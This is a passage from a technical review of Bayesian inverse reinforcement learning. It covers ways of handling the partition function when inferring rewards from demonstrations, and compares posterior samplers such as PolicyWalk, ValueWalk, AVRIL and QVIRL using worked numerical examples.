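The third paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), does omit the partition function. It states that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(βω·Φ), where ω is the vector of weights. This is correct when the demonstration varies and ω is fixed. The paper then inserts the expression into Bayes' theorem, where ω varies, and obtains a belief proportional to exp(βω·ΣΦ) × P(ω), summing over the demonstrations, without the factor Z(ω). The weights can have any length up to one, so even perfectly symmetric features would not justify the omission.

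Suppose every available route is 10 miles long, and the driver picks the only one with a scenic stretch, which lasts 2 miles. The chosen route's feature totals are 10 for distance and 2 for scenery. With a uniform prior, the formula without Z peaks where the weights point in the same direction as these totals, at about 0.98 for distance and 0.20 for scenery, so the learner infers that the driver mainly likes long journeys. With Z, the 10 miles common to all routes cancel, and the likelihood depends only on the weight for scenery.

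Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations only to form a starting belief about the reward. The robot then shows the person sets of trajectories and asks which trajectory in each set they prefer, so the answers can correct some of the error. The more demonstrations the person gave at the start, the more answers this correction will take.

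## How can the partition function be handled when there are too many trajectories to sum?

Z(θ) is easy to compute when the demonstrator chooses among a few actions, as in the corridor, where each denominator had two terms. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), which deals with rewards that depend on more than the current state, starts from the same softmax over actions. Most of the computation goes into Q*, because the learner has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. Once it has Q*, adding up the exponentials takes almost no computation.

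The sum becomes harder if the learner is unsure of the Q-values. QVIRL keeps a normal distribution over them and has to average the softmax over that distribution. Bajgar and colleagues do this with an approximate formula that shrinks each difference between Q-values more when that difference is more uncertain. With β = 2 and an expected difference of 1, the better of two actions has probability 0.88 if the difference is certain, and about 0.79 if its variance is 1. They checked the formula against 10,000 random samples for two actions and found it reasonably accurate, though less so as the correlation between the Q-values fell. They recommend the formula over sampling during training, which made training unstable.

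When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the sum over actions becomes an integral (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025). If the action is a single number, a computer can still evaluate the integral on a fine grid. Integrating over whole trajectories is much harder. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained a simulated arm with seven joints to insert a peg in a hole, setting the torques 20 times a second. A five-second motion consists of 700 torques, and Z is an integral over all of them.

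The backward pass through the states gives Z exactly in small discrete problems, but it doesn't help here because it needs a value for every state. A grid with ten values for each of seven joint angles and seven joint velocities has 10¹⁴ states. More generally, Levine and Koltun (2012) note in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that the computation required grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space.

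### Two integrals at once

A learner with a continuous space of rewards also cannot compute the evidence P(D), which is an integral over rewards. Samplers such as Metropolis-Hastings avoid computing it. From the current reward θ, the sampler proposes a nearby reward θ′ and divides the posterior density at θ′ by the density at θ. It moves to θ′ with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Over many steps, it visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. P(D) cancels from the ratio, but the factor [Z(θ)/Z(θ′)]^K remains, where K is the number of demonstrations.

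Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, first presented in 2006, named this situation "doubly intractable". An MCMC sampler is exact only after infinitely many steps, and here each step requires an intractable computation. They also recommend the term "partition function" over "normalising constant", because calling a function of θ a constant invites confusion.

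Hoegerman and Losey's cup example is useful for comparing the approximations because its Z has an exact formula. The two rewards were −5(s + 1) for "horizontal" and −(π/2 − s) for "vertical", where s is the demonstrated angle. With β = 1, the exact belief in "horizontal" after a horizontal demonstration (s = 0) is 95%, which is the value the approximations should match.

### Averaging over random trajectories

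The simplest method is to draw N trajectories uniformly at random and average exp(βR) over them. This average approaches Z divided by the volume of the trajectory space. The volume is the same for every reward, so it cancels. Hoegerman and Losey show that the error in the cup example shrinks to zero as N grows, and note that sampling requires knowing the space of possible trajectories.

Few uniform samples fall in the region that contributes most to Z. Under the "horizontal" reward, 63% of Z comes from angles below 0.2 radians, but a set of ten uniform samples misses that region about a quarter of the time. Reducing the typical error in this Z to 10% takes about 290 samples. With β = 25, the important region is 25 times narrower, and the same accuracy takes about 9,700 samples. Extra dimensions increase the number even more. If a trajectory consisted of ten such angles, each with the same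 reward, the same accuracy would take about 88 million samples even at β = 1.

Importance sampling draws more trajectories from promising regions and corrects for having done so. If q(ξ) is the density from which the learner draws trajectory ξ, then

Z(θ) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(βR(ξⱼ,θ)) / q(ξⱼ),

where the sum runs over M sampled trajectories. Dividing by q gives less weight to the regions that the learner sampled too often. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid solving for a near-optimal policy under each candidate reward, which is impractical in large state spaces. Finn and colleagues describe their sampling distribution as uniform, and mention another method that samples close to the demonstrations.

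Some earlier methods dropped the division by q. Finn and colleagues show that this makes the estimate inconsistent, meaning that more samples do not remove the error. In the cup example, suppose the learner draws angles near the horizontal demonstration, with density proportional to exp(−5s), and takes plain averages. As samples increase, its belief in "horizontal" settles at 71% instead of 95%.

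The best q for a given reward is proportional to exp(βR) itself, and a single sample would then suffice. But a learner that could work with this density would already know Z. Finn and colleagues' method, guided cost learning, approaches it step by step:

1. The robot executes its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. The learner updates the reward, using the demonstrations for the numerator and all recorded trajectories for Z.
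3. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy a little under the new reward, so the next trajectories come from regions that this reward rates highly.

Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the samples for Z when they used small batches. Otherwise the objective often became unbounded, probably because the learner could keep raising the reward of the demonstrations without raising its estimate of Z, which is also what goes wrong when Z is left out.

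Guided cost learning outperformed relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a real robot. It had 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, and both methods used a neural network to represent the reward. Guided cost learning placed a dish in a rack in 100% of trials, against 0% for the older method, and poured almonds into a cup in 84.7%, against 10%. In the simulated tasks, extra samples generally did not help the older methods, because all their samples came from the same distribution.

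The pouring result is less encouraging if the goal is to learn the reward rather than the behaviour. When Finn and colleagues discarded the robot's policy and trained a new one on the learned reward, its success rate fell to 34%. They attribute the drop to a reward that explains the demonstrations only locally.

Guided cost learning also looks for a single reward, whereas a Bayesian learner needs Z for many. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out that the ideal sampling distribution for the true reward is the distribution of the demonstrations. That distribution can be a poor choice for other rewards. In the cup example, 20 uniform samples estimate Z for "vertical" to within about 10%. The distribution that is ideal for "horizontal" needs about 11,600 samples to reach the same accuracy, because it hardly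 ever produces an upright cup.

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses importance sampling to estimate Z. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) proposes a new way to generate and weight the comparison trajectories, so that the learner doesn't need to keep them all.

### The maximum, and how sharp it is

Another approximation replaces the integral with its largest value, Zmax(θ) = exp(β × the highest reward any trajectory earns under θ). A planner can find that trajectory, so the method is convenient for robots. In the cup example, the highest rewards are −5 for "horizontal" and 0 for "vertical". For the horizontal demonstration with β = 1, the scores are 1 and exp(−π/2) = 0.208, which gives an 83% belief in "horizontal". This is far better than the 3% that results from leaving out Z, but short of 95%.

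The error of this method does not always vanish as β → ∞, contrary to Hoegerman and Losey's Proposition 3. A demonstration at s = π/12 (15 degrees) is a counterexample. Its reward is 5π/12 below the best possible under both hypotheses, so the method scores them equally and the belief stays at 50% for every β. The exact belief is 80% at β = 1 and tends to 83% as β → ∞.

The missing factor is the width of the peak. Under "horizontal", the reward falls by 5 for every radian away from the best angle, and under "vertical" by 1. A demonstrator who wants a horizontal cup concentrates their demonstrations in a band one fifth as wide, so each angle in that band is more probable. For large β, Z is close to Zmax divided by the product of β and the slope. Both widths shrink as β grows, but their ratio stays at 5, so the exact odds at s = π/12 tend to 5 to 1.

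| Treatment of Z | s = 0, β = 1 | s = π/12, β = 1 | s = π/12, β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| Left out | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Maximum | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximum divided by β × slope | 96% | 83% | 83% |

*Belief in "horizontal" in the cup example.*

The proof of Proposition 3 writes Z as a term for the best trajectory plus terms for a finite number of worse ones. The terms for the worse trajectories vanish as β grows, so the argument holds for a finite set of trajectories with a single best one. In a continuous space, however, there are always trajectories almost as good as the best. Hoegerman's (2024) master's thesis, *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction*, which incorporates the paper, repeats the proposition and proof unchanged.

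In the cup example, the 50% error matters less than it may seem. At β = 1, a demonstrator who wants the cup horizontal shows an angle beyond π/12 about 27% of the time. At β = 5, this happens about once in 700 demonstrations. The two methods disagree noticeably only at angles in a band around π/12, which narrows as β grows, and consistent demonstrators rarely show angles in that band.

Rarity does not help if the rewards differ only in sharpness. Suppose the two candidates are −5s and −s. Both favour a horizontal cup, but the first is stricter. For large β, a demonstrator with the strict reward shows an average angle of 1/(5β). At that angle, the exact belief in the strict reward is 69%, while using the maximum gives 31%, and neither figure changes as β grows. After ten demonstrations averaging that angle, the exact odds are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the strict reward, while using the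 maximum gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 against it. A continuous space of rewards usually contains many such pairs.

According to Hoegerman and Losey's Proposition 4, the maximum is at least as accurate as uniform sampling when β is large. This also fails at s = π/12, though narrowly. With any fixed number of samples, as β grows, the sampled belief tends to 100% in five runs out of six and to 0% in the sixth, for an average error of 28 percentage points, compared with 33 for the maximum. Averaged evenly over all angles, the maximum is more accurate at high β, because random samples keep shifting the angle at which the belief flips. With β fixed and enough samples, sampling is more accurate, since its error goes to zero.

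Laplace's method restores the width by fitting a bell curve to the peak. Levine and Koltun apply it to tasks without randomness. Let g be the gradient of the trajectory's total reward with respect to the demonstrated actions, H the matrix of second derivatives, and d the number of action variables. Taking β as 1, the approximate log-likelihood is

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term is zero if the demonstration lies exactly at a peak, and becomes more negative the further it is from one. The second term is larger when the peak is sharper. If a demonstration sits at the peak of two candidate rewards, and one has four times the curvature of the other along a single dimension, the demonstration is twice as likely under the more sharply curved reward. Hoegerman and Losey list this paper among those that use the maximum, but the maximum alone has no equivalent of the second term.

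Levine and Koltun expand the reward around the demonstration instead of searching for the best trajectory, so their method needs only demonstrations that no small change would improve. They give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. But the method ignores the better routes the driver could have taken, which are also evidence about the reward.

The formula fails if the demonstration lies in a valley, where the logarithm may be undefined. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that makes the surface curve downwards, then gradually reduce its weight to zero. The formula also fails for the cup, because its rewards have no curvature and its best angles lie at the ends of the range. The appropriate correction there is the slope, as in the last row of the table. *Diversity in Action* (2020) uses Laplace's method to infer the rewards of several interacting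 agents.

### When the demonstration is a reward function

Inverse reward design needs a similar constant, but its data is a proxy reward written by an engineer instead of trajectories. The learner evaluates how well the resulting behaviour would score under each candidate for the true reward. Here Z is an integral over all the proxies the engineer could have written. For each proxy, the learner must solve a planning problem to find how a robot would behave under it.

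Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over randomly drawn proxies. They found that it helped to add a term for the candidate reward itself, treated as though the engineer had written it down exactly. (Their printed formula omits the exponential from this term, presumably by mistake.) A robot that optimises the candidate reward scores about as high as possible on that reward, so the extra term adds a near-maximum value that random draws might miss. If β grows while the number of draws stays fixed, this term dominates the sum and the method reduces to taking the maximum, so it also ignores width.

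Their other approximation treats the proxy as demonstrations. The learner plans with the proxy, records the average features of the resulting behaviour, and proceeds as if it had seen β demonstrations with those features. Z becomes an integral over trajectories, raised to the power β. β now counts demonstrations instead of measuring the consistency of one, which can change the result. In the cup example, five demonstrations at π/12 with β = 1 give "horizontal" a belief of 99.9%, whereas a single demonstration with β = 5 gives 83%.

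Planning for every proxy takes a lot of computation, so *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) stores trajectories for each proxy and reuses them for every candidate reward. It also has the engineer choose from a small set of proxies, which shortens the sum. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the engineer write a separate reward for each environment and treats each one as an observation of a common true reward. The learner then needs a normalising constant for every environment.

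### Cancelling Z by simulation

Simulating a demonstrator is much easier than computing Z. Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, trace this observation to the original Metropolis algorithm of 1953. A sampler that compares two trajectories under the same reward needs only the ratio of their probabilities, in which Z(θ) cancels because both have the same θ.

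Murray and colleagues' exchange algorithm uses such simulations to compare two rewards. Suppose there is one demonstration, ξ, and the sampler considers moving from θ to θ′. It first simulates a demonstration x under the proposed reward θ′. Assuming that a proposal from θ to θ′ is as likely as the reverse, it accepts the move with probability 1 or the following ratio, whichever is smaller:

[P(θ′) exp(βR(ξ,θ′)) / P(θ) exp(βR(ξ,θ))] × [exp(βR(x,θ)) / exp(βR(x,θ′))].

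The first bracket compares how well the two rewards explain the real demonstration, without Z. The second makes the opposite comparison for the simulated demonstration, and its average over simulations is exactly the missing factor, Z(θ)/Z(θ′). A single simulation gives a noisy estimate of that factor, but Murray and colleagues prove that the sampler still converges to the correct posterior.

In the cup example, with s = 0 and β = 1, the expression reduces to exp(6x) for a move from "vertical" to "horizontal". This is never below 1, so the sampler always accepts. For a move from "horizontal" to "vertical", it simulates an angle x under "vertical", usually close to π/2, and accepts with probability exp(−6x), which averages 0.052. The sampler is therefore 19 times as likely to leave "vertical" as "horizontal". It spends 95% of its time at "horizontal", which matches the exact posterior probability,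 without computing Z.

The proof requires x to be an exact draw from the softmax distribution under θ′. Haran and colleagues note that exact draws are impossible or take too much computation in most models of interest. In 2010, the statistician Faming Liang proposed double Metropolis-Hastings, which replaces the exact draw with the last state of a second, inner sampler that moves through possible demonstrations. Hoegerman and Losey applied this algorithm to reward learning.

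The inner sampler has to run long enough. In Hoegerman and Losey's version, it starts from one of the human demonstrations, so stopping too early pulls the posterior towards the prior. For example, if there were only one demonstration and the sampler stopped before moving, x would equal ξ, the two brackets would cancel except for the prior, and the data would have no effect on the posterior.

Hoegerman and Losey describe their method as learning the reward asymptotically. According to Haran and colleagues, however, this requires the inner and outer samplers' run lengths to keep growing together, which is impractical. If the inner sampler's run length is fixed, the usual convergence checks do not measure how far the result is from the true posterior.

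### Reusing one simulated demonstration

With K demonstrations, the missing factor is [Z(θ)/Z(θ′)]^K. Cancelling it exactly requires K independent simulated demonstrations, one for each real demonstration, which Murray and colleagues call a replacement data set. Hoegerman and Losey's printed pseudocode draws a single trajectory and uses it K times. The Z terms disappear from the formula either way, but reusing one trajectory means the sampler no longer converges to the correct posterior.

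A choice between two options shows the difference. Reward A gives the options weights of 3 and 1, so a demonstrator with reward A picks the first with probability 3/4. Reward B gives them equal weights, so the probability is 1/2. The two rewards are equally probable before any demonstrations, and the demonstrator then picks the first option twice. The true odds in favour of A are now (3/4)² / (1/2)² = 2.25.

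When one simulated choice is counted twice, the sampler always accepts a proposed move from B to A. For a move from A to B, the real choices contribute a factor of 1/9 to the acceptance ratio. Half of the time, the choice simulated under B is the first option, which multiplies the ratio by 9, so the sampler accepts. The other half of the time, it accepts with probability 1/9. The average acceptance probability is therefore 5/9, and the odds in favour of A are 9/5 = 1.8. With two separate simulated choices, the average would be 4/9, which gives the correct odds of 2.25.

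The gap widens with more evidence. If the demonstrator picks the first option ten times out of ten, the true odds are about 58 to 1, but reusing a simulated choice gives odds of 2 to 1. More observations cannot raise these odds above 2 to 1, because half of the simulated choices cancel all the evidence at once.

Smaller steps between rewards reduce the bias. If the sampler must pass through an intermediate reward with weights of √3 and 1, the odds after two observations are 1.98. With nine evenly spaced intermediate rewards, they are 2.19. Hoegerman and Losey's pseudocode proposes rewards near the current one, so the bias in practice depends on the step size and the number of demonstrations. Simulating K demonstrations removes the bias at any step size.

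### Tests with simulated and real people

Hoegerman and Losey compared four treatments of Z in simulations of pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee: ignoring it, uniform sampling, the maximum, and double Metropolis-Hastings. Each reward had two features, such as the angle of the door and the robot's height above the table. For each task, they simulated 100 people with random reward weights and drew three demonstrations per person from the softmax model. They set β to 5 for noisy people and 25 for consistent ones. In preliminary runs, people with a β below 5 acted almost at random, and those with a β above 25 always chose the best trajectory.

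Error was the distance between the true weights and the average of the learner's estimates. Ignoring Z gave the largest error in all three tasks, and double Metropolis-Hastings gave the smallest in every task at both values of β. In the box-pushing task with β = 5, its advantage over ignoring Z (t = 7.8), using the maximum (t = 3.7) and sampling (t = 3.0) was statistically significant.

The maximum's larger error at β = 25 is what the calculation with the strict and relaxed rewards would suggest, even though Proposition 3 would lead one to expect the maximum to be nearly exact there. The simulated people behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so the experiment shows the effect of the approximation without any error from the behaviour model.

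The user study had ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before. The robot moved along an initial path, and participants pushed its arm to correct the motion. The three tasks were pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, offering someone coffee and then moving away, and pushing a box. For each of three sets of reward weights per task, participants watched the ideal motion and then tried to teach it to the robot. The experimenters could therefore measure the error against a known reward, but no participant taught the robot a preference of their own.

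Hoegerman and Losey also compared a learner that treated each correction as a separate choice with one that allowed each correction to depend on the one before. For the second learner, Z is an integral over whole sequences of corrections, and one simulated sequence is the correct counterpart of one real sequence, so reuse is not an issue. This learner had the lower error. The reported statistic, F(1,29) = 10.1, gives a p-value of about 0.0035, not the printed "p < .001". Its 29 degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis counted 30 combinations of person and task as separate cases, although they came from ten people.

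When the learner allowed for dependence, double Metropolis-Hastings had lower error than each of the three alternatives. It also had lower regret, which is the reward lost, measured with the true weights, when the robot follows the trajectory that is best under the learned weights. In the cup example, the method took 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of steps. Simulating an angle is quick, so the extra time would be larger where each simulated demonstration needs a long inner run or a slow physics simulator.

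### Alternatives from statistics and robotics

*A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) describes a generalised exchange algorithm that draws several simulated data sets at each step to estimate the ratio of the Z terms more accurately. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) notes that exchange samplers can be slow to explore the posterior even when exact draws are available.

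Pseudo-marginal methods put a random estimate of the likelihood into the acceptance ratio, and they still converge to the exact posterior if the estimate is positive and correct on average. But the likelihood contains 1/Z. If an estimate of Z is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1, but its reciprocal averages 1.33 rather than 1. Russian roulette corrects this by summing a random number of terms in a series, but Haran and colleagues judge that it takes a lot of computation because it needs many estimates of Z. Yang, Quiroz and colleagues, in *A Correlated Pseudo-Marginal Approach to Doubly Intractable Problems*, propose another estimator that is correct on average. It can be negative, so their sampler uses its absolute value.

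Recent robotics papers more often avoid Z than compute it. *ELEMENTAL* (2024) maximises the likelihood by following its gradient, which is the difference between the average features of the demonstrations and those expected under the current reward. It obtains the expected features by training a policy for that reward, so it never needs the value of Z. However, it produces a single best reward rather than a posterior. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) keeps a distribution over goals but fits an approximation to it directly, since Z is hard to estimate. The accuracy of the resulting uncertainty is therefore limited by how well the approximation fits.

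*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses a special case in which the ratio of two Z terms has a simple meaning. Suppose one hypothesis is that the demonstrator wants to move a cup to the table, and the other adds that the cup must stay upright. If 1% of the motions simulated under the first hypothesis keep the cup upright, the second hypothesis has a Z one hundredth as large. An upright demonstration is then 100 times as probable under the second hypothesis, even if keeping the cup upright takes the demonstrator almost no extra effort. The learner can estimate this ratio by counting simulated motions, though it would again need a great many of them if very few satisfy the constraint.

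## How is the posterior over rewards computed, and can its stated uncertainty be trusted?

To compute the posterior, a sampler has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, and there may be many thousands of candidates. On a small grid, each plan takes a fraction of a second. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that planning with a deep neural network can take hours, which makes thousands of repetitions impractical. Researchers have reduced this computation in several ways, some of which make the posterior less accurate.

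### Sampling rewards with PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves computation by reusing old plans. It moves over a grid of reward vectors:

1. Pick a random reward vector R on the grid and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and improving its actions.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid, R̃, at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R̃.
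4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, run policy iteration from π to find the new optimal policy. Otherwise keep π, which is still optimal.
5. Accept or reject the move to R̃ by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, using the ratio of the two posterior densities. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 is quick because the values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the reward, V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. A small change in the reward usually changes the optimal policy in few or no states, so step 4 seldom needs more than a few rounds. The densities in step 5 must include the softmax denominators missing from the 2007 formula.

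Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states N, as long as the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because the learner can rescale the rewards afterwards. But shrinking the rewards shrinks the differences between Q-values, so the same demonstrations provide less evidence about the reward. To keep the same posterior, the learner would have to multiply β by N. Their bound has β in its exponent, so it would then grow exponentially with N.

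### Sampling Q-values with ValueWalk

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards takes only simple arithmetic. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore proposes Q-values and reads the reward off the Bellman equation:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. For the coffee drinker in the corridor, Q(Hall, right) was 0.729 and the best Q-value in the Passage was 0.81. The implied reward for stepping right from the Hall is therefore 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0. If the sampler proposes raising Q(Hall, right) to 0.8, the implied reward becomes 0.071, and no planning is necessary.

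The prior is a density over rewards, while the sampler moves through Q-values, so the density needs a correction for the change of variables. In matrix form the Bellman equation is R = (I − γP)Q, where P holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next if the agent always takes the best action. The prior density of a set of Q-values is then

p(Q) = p_R((I − γP)Q) × det(I − γP).

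The determinant is the factor by which the volume of a small region of Q-values changes when the sampler converts it into rewards. In the corridor, it is 1 whenever the best plan eventually ends the visit. If the best plan is to pace back and forth for ever, going right from the Hall and left from the Passage, the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Without it, the prior would give such rewards 5.3 times too much weight relative to the others. In their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to the samples.

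The conversion is also smooth if a softmax replaces the maximum, so the sampler can compute the gradient of the posterior density. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses this gradient to propose distant but still probable points, whereas PolicyWalk's short steps produce long runs of nearly identical samples. To compare samplers fairly, Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, which is the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would give.

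| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

*Seconds per effective sample.*

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of 13, and working with Q-values for the remaining 24. On the nine-state grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' samples, as one would expect if both draw from the true posterior.

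ValueWalk is still slow in larger problems. In three standard control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours, mostly on a graphics processor.

A sampler also has to run long enough. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* deals with demonstrations from several people who may have different rewards. Its sampler alternates between assigning trajectories to groups and updating each group's reward, and also infers the number of groups. In a test with two simulated types of demonstrator, a run of 500 sweeps sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. A run with the same settings that stopped after 300 sweeps ended with three groups and many trajectories in the wrong group.

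### Estimating the likelihood from earlier tasks

In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid planning during sampling by using demonstrations from earlier tasks with known rewards. Their method uses similar actions in similar states to estimate how likely an action is under a candidate reward, and gives more weight to tasks whose rewards are close to the candidate. They prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The proof requires unlimited demonstrations from both the old tasks and the new one, and old rewards that cover the whole space of possible rewards.

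Mandyam and colleagues used only two to four earlier rewards in their experiments. In a grid with four states, one earlier reward was 1 in the first state, the other was 1 in the second, and each was 0 elsewhere. With the Gaussian weights and straight-line distances they chose, the printed likelihood depends only on the difference between the rewards of the first two states. They nevertheless report a posterior concentrated around the true reward, which is 1 in the fourth state. The information about that state must have come from somewhere else, such as the prior or further training data.

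### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner picks a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar brought this approach to the problem with a method called AVRIL. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and another outputs Q-values. For each recorded step from (s,a) to (s′,a′), AVRIL tries to maximise

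log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ p(R(s,a))) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)),

where q is the approximate posterior and p the prior. The opening term is the usual softmax log-likelihood, with its denominator. The KL divergence, which measures how far q is from p, penalises departures from the prior. The last term ties the two networks together. Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) is the reward that the Q-values imply for this step, and q has to give it a high density. The number λ sets the strength of the tie.

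AVRIL never has to solve a planning problem, and it converged within five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours. But a Q-function belongs to a single reward, while q is supposed to describe many. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the joint fit "theoretically suspect". Many Q-functions are compatible with a few demonstrations, each implying a different reward, and this variation is a large part of the true uncertainty. Because AVRIL has only one Q-function, the last term favours a narrow q around the reward which that function implies.

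The choice of λ strongly affects the width of the posterior. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the implied reward is 0, the variance that maximises the expression is 1 − λ. At λ = 0.1 the posterior is therefore almost as wide as the prior, and at λ = 1 it collapses to a point. Repeating the same step a hundred times does not change this variance, because each repetition adds the same terms. In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues observed similar behaviour on a grid with nine states. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight of the states, while lowering λ to 0.1 essentially restored the prior. They add that the AVRIL paper does not explain how to choose λ.

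In Chan and van der Schaar's main test, AVRIL used hospital records to predict when doctors in intensive care would put a patient on a ventilator. Its predictions were at least as accurate as those of the imitation methods they compared it with. However, the predictions come from the Q-values, so the test does not check the width of the posterior.

QVIRL keeps the uncertainty over Q-values that AVRIL discards. It models the Q-values with a normal distribution and derives the distribution of rewards from it through the Bellman equation. This calculation needs the largest Q-value across actions, but the largest of several normal variables is not normal. Bajgar and colleagues therefore approximate it with a normal variable of about the same mean and variance, adding one action at a time. Outside the Atari games, each training run took between 2 and 15 minutes on a single processor core.

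### Do the 90% intervals contain the truth?

Bajgar and colleagues tested the three methods on 100 random grids of 8 by 8 states. In each grid, a simulated demonstrator with β = 2 provided five demonstrations of five steps each. ValueWalk's 5,000 samples served as the reference posterior. Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL two advantages by choosing a version that uses the transition probabilities and setting λ to the value that worked best on ten extra grids.

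| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true rewards inside 90% intervals | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Share of the demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return of the risk-averse policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

*Returns use the true reward, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100.*

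AVRIL is overconfident, since almost half of the true rewards lie outside its 90% intervals. Its policy for the mean reward also does worse than acting at random.

QVIRL's coverage is close to perfect, but coverage is a weak test here. The true rewards came from the same normal distribution that the learners used as their prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have 90% of the true rewards inside its intervals. The log density separates QVIRL from such a learner only slightly. If the paper's figures are averages per state, the prior would score about −2.52, compared with −2.44 for QVIRL. A small difference is understandable because 25 steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 states. The returns are better evidence that QVIRL learned something useful.

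The simulated demonstrators also followed the softmax rule that the learners assumed, with the same β. Under these conditions, exact Bayesian inference is calibrated by construction. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy each approximation loses, and QVIRL loses little. We cannot conclude from this experiment that a 90% interval would contain a real person's reward 90% of the time, because real people may not follow the softmax rule.

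Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on raw pixels, using 20 demonstrations each of the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. They compared it with AVRIL and with IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function. In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7, IQ-Learn 20.0 and AVRIL −5.2. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, IQ-Learn 740 and AVRIL 658.

QVIRL's action probabilities are less impressive on Atari. It gave the demonstrator's held-out actions an average log probability of −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, much better than the other methods' best results of −8.79 and −8.99. But both games have six actions, so uniform guessing would score −1.79 per action. If the reported figures are also per action, QVIRL predicted the demonstrator's actions worse than uniform guessing would, despite playing well. No reference posterior exists for these games, so nobody has checked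 the reward intervals.

### The average reward or the most probable one?

Ramachandran and Amir showed that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss. This follows because the expected return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy with the highest average return is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward, and the learner needs only the posterior mean to find it.

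Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward instead of the posterior mean, because the mean averages over infinitely many rewards that contradict the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states, with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The learner is given the optimal action in every state, which is to try to move right. It is also given the three middle rewards and told that the other two lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean stays at the left end once it is there, contrary to the demonstrations, while the most probable reward leads to the correct policy.

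The example favours the most probable reward from the start, because the prior peaks at the true values of 0.1 and 1. The prior mean equals the true reward, as Choi and Kim describe it, only before they restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1. After the restriction, the prior means are 0.47 and 0.54, while the peaks stay where they were. A uniform prior removes this advantage, but the posterior mean then does even worse, choosing the wrong action in two states. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average loss over all rewards that remain plausible, including some for which staying at the left end is correct.

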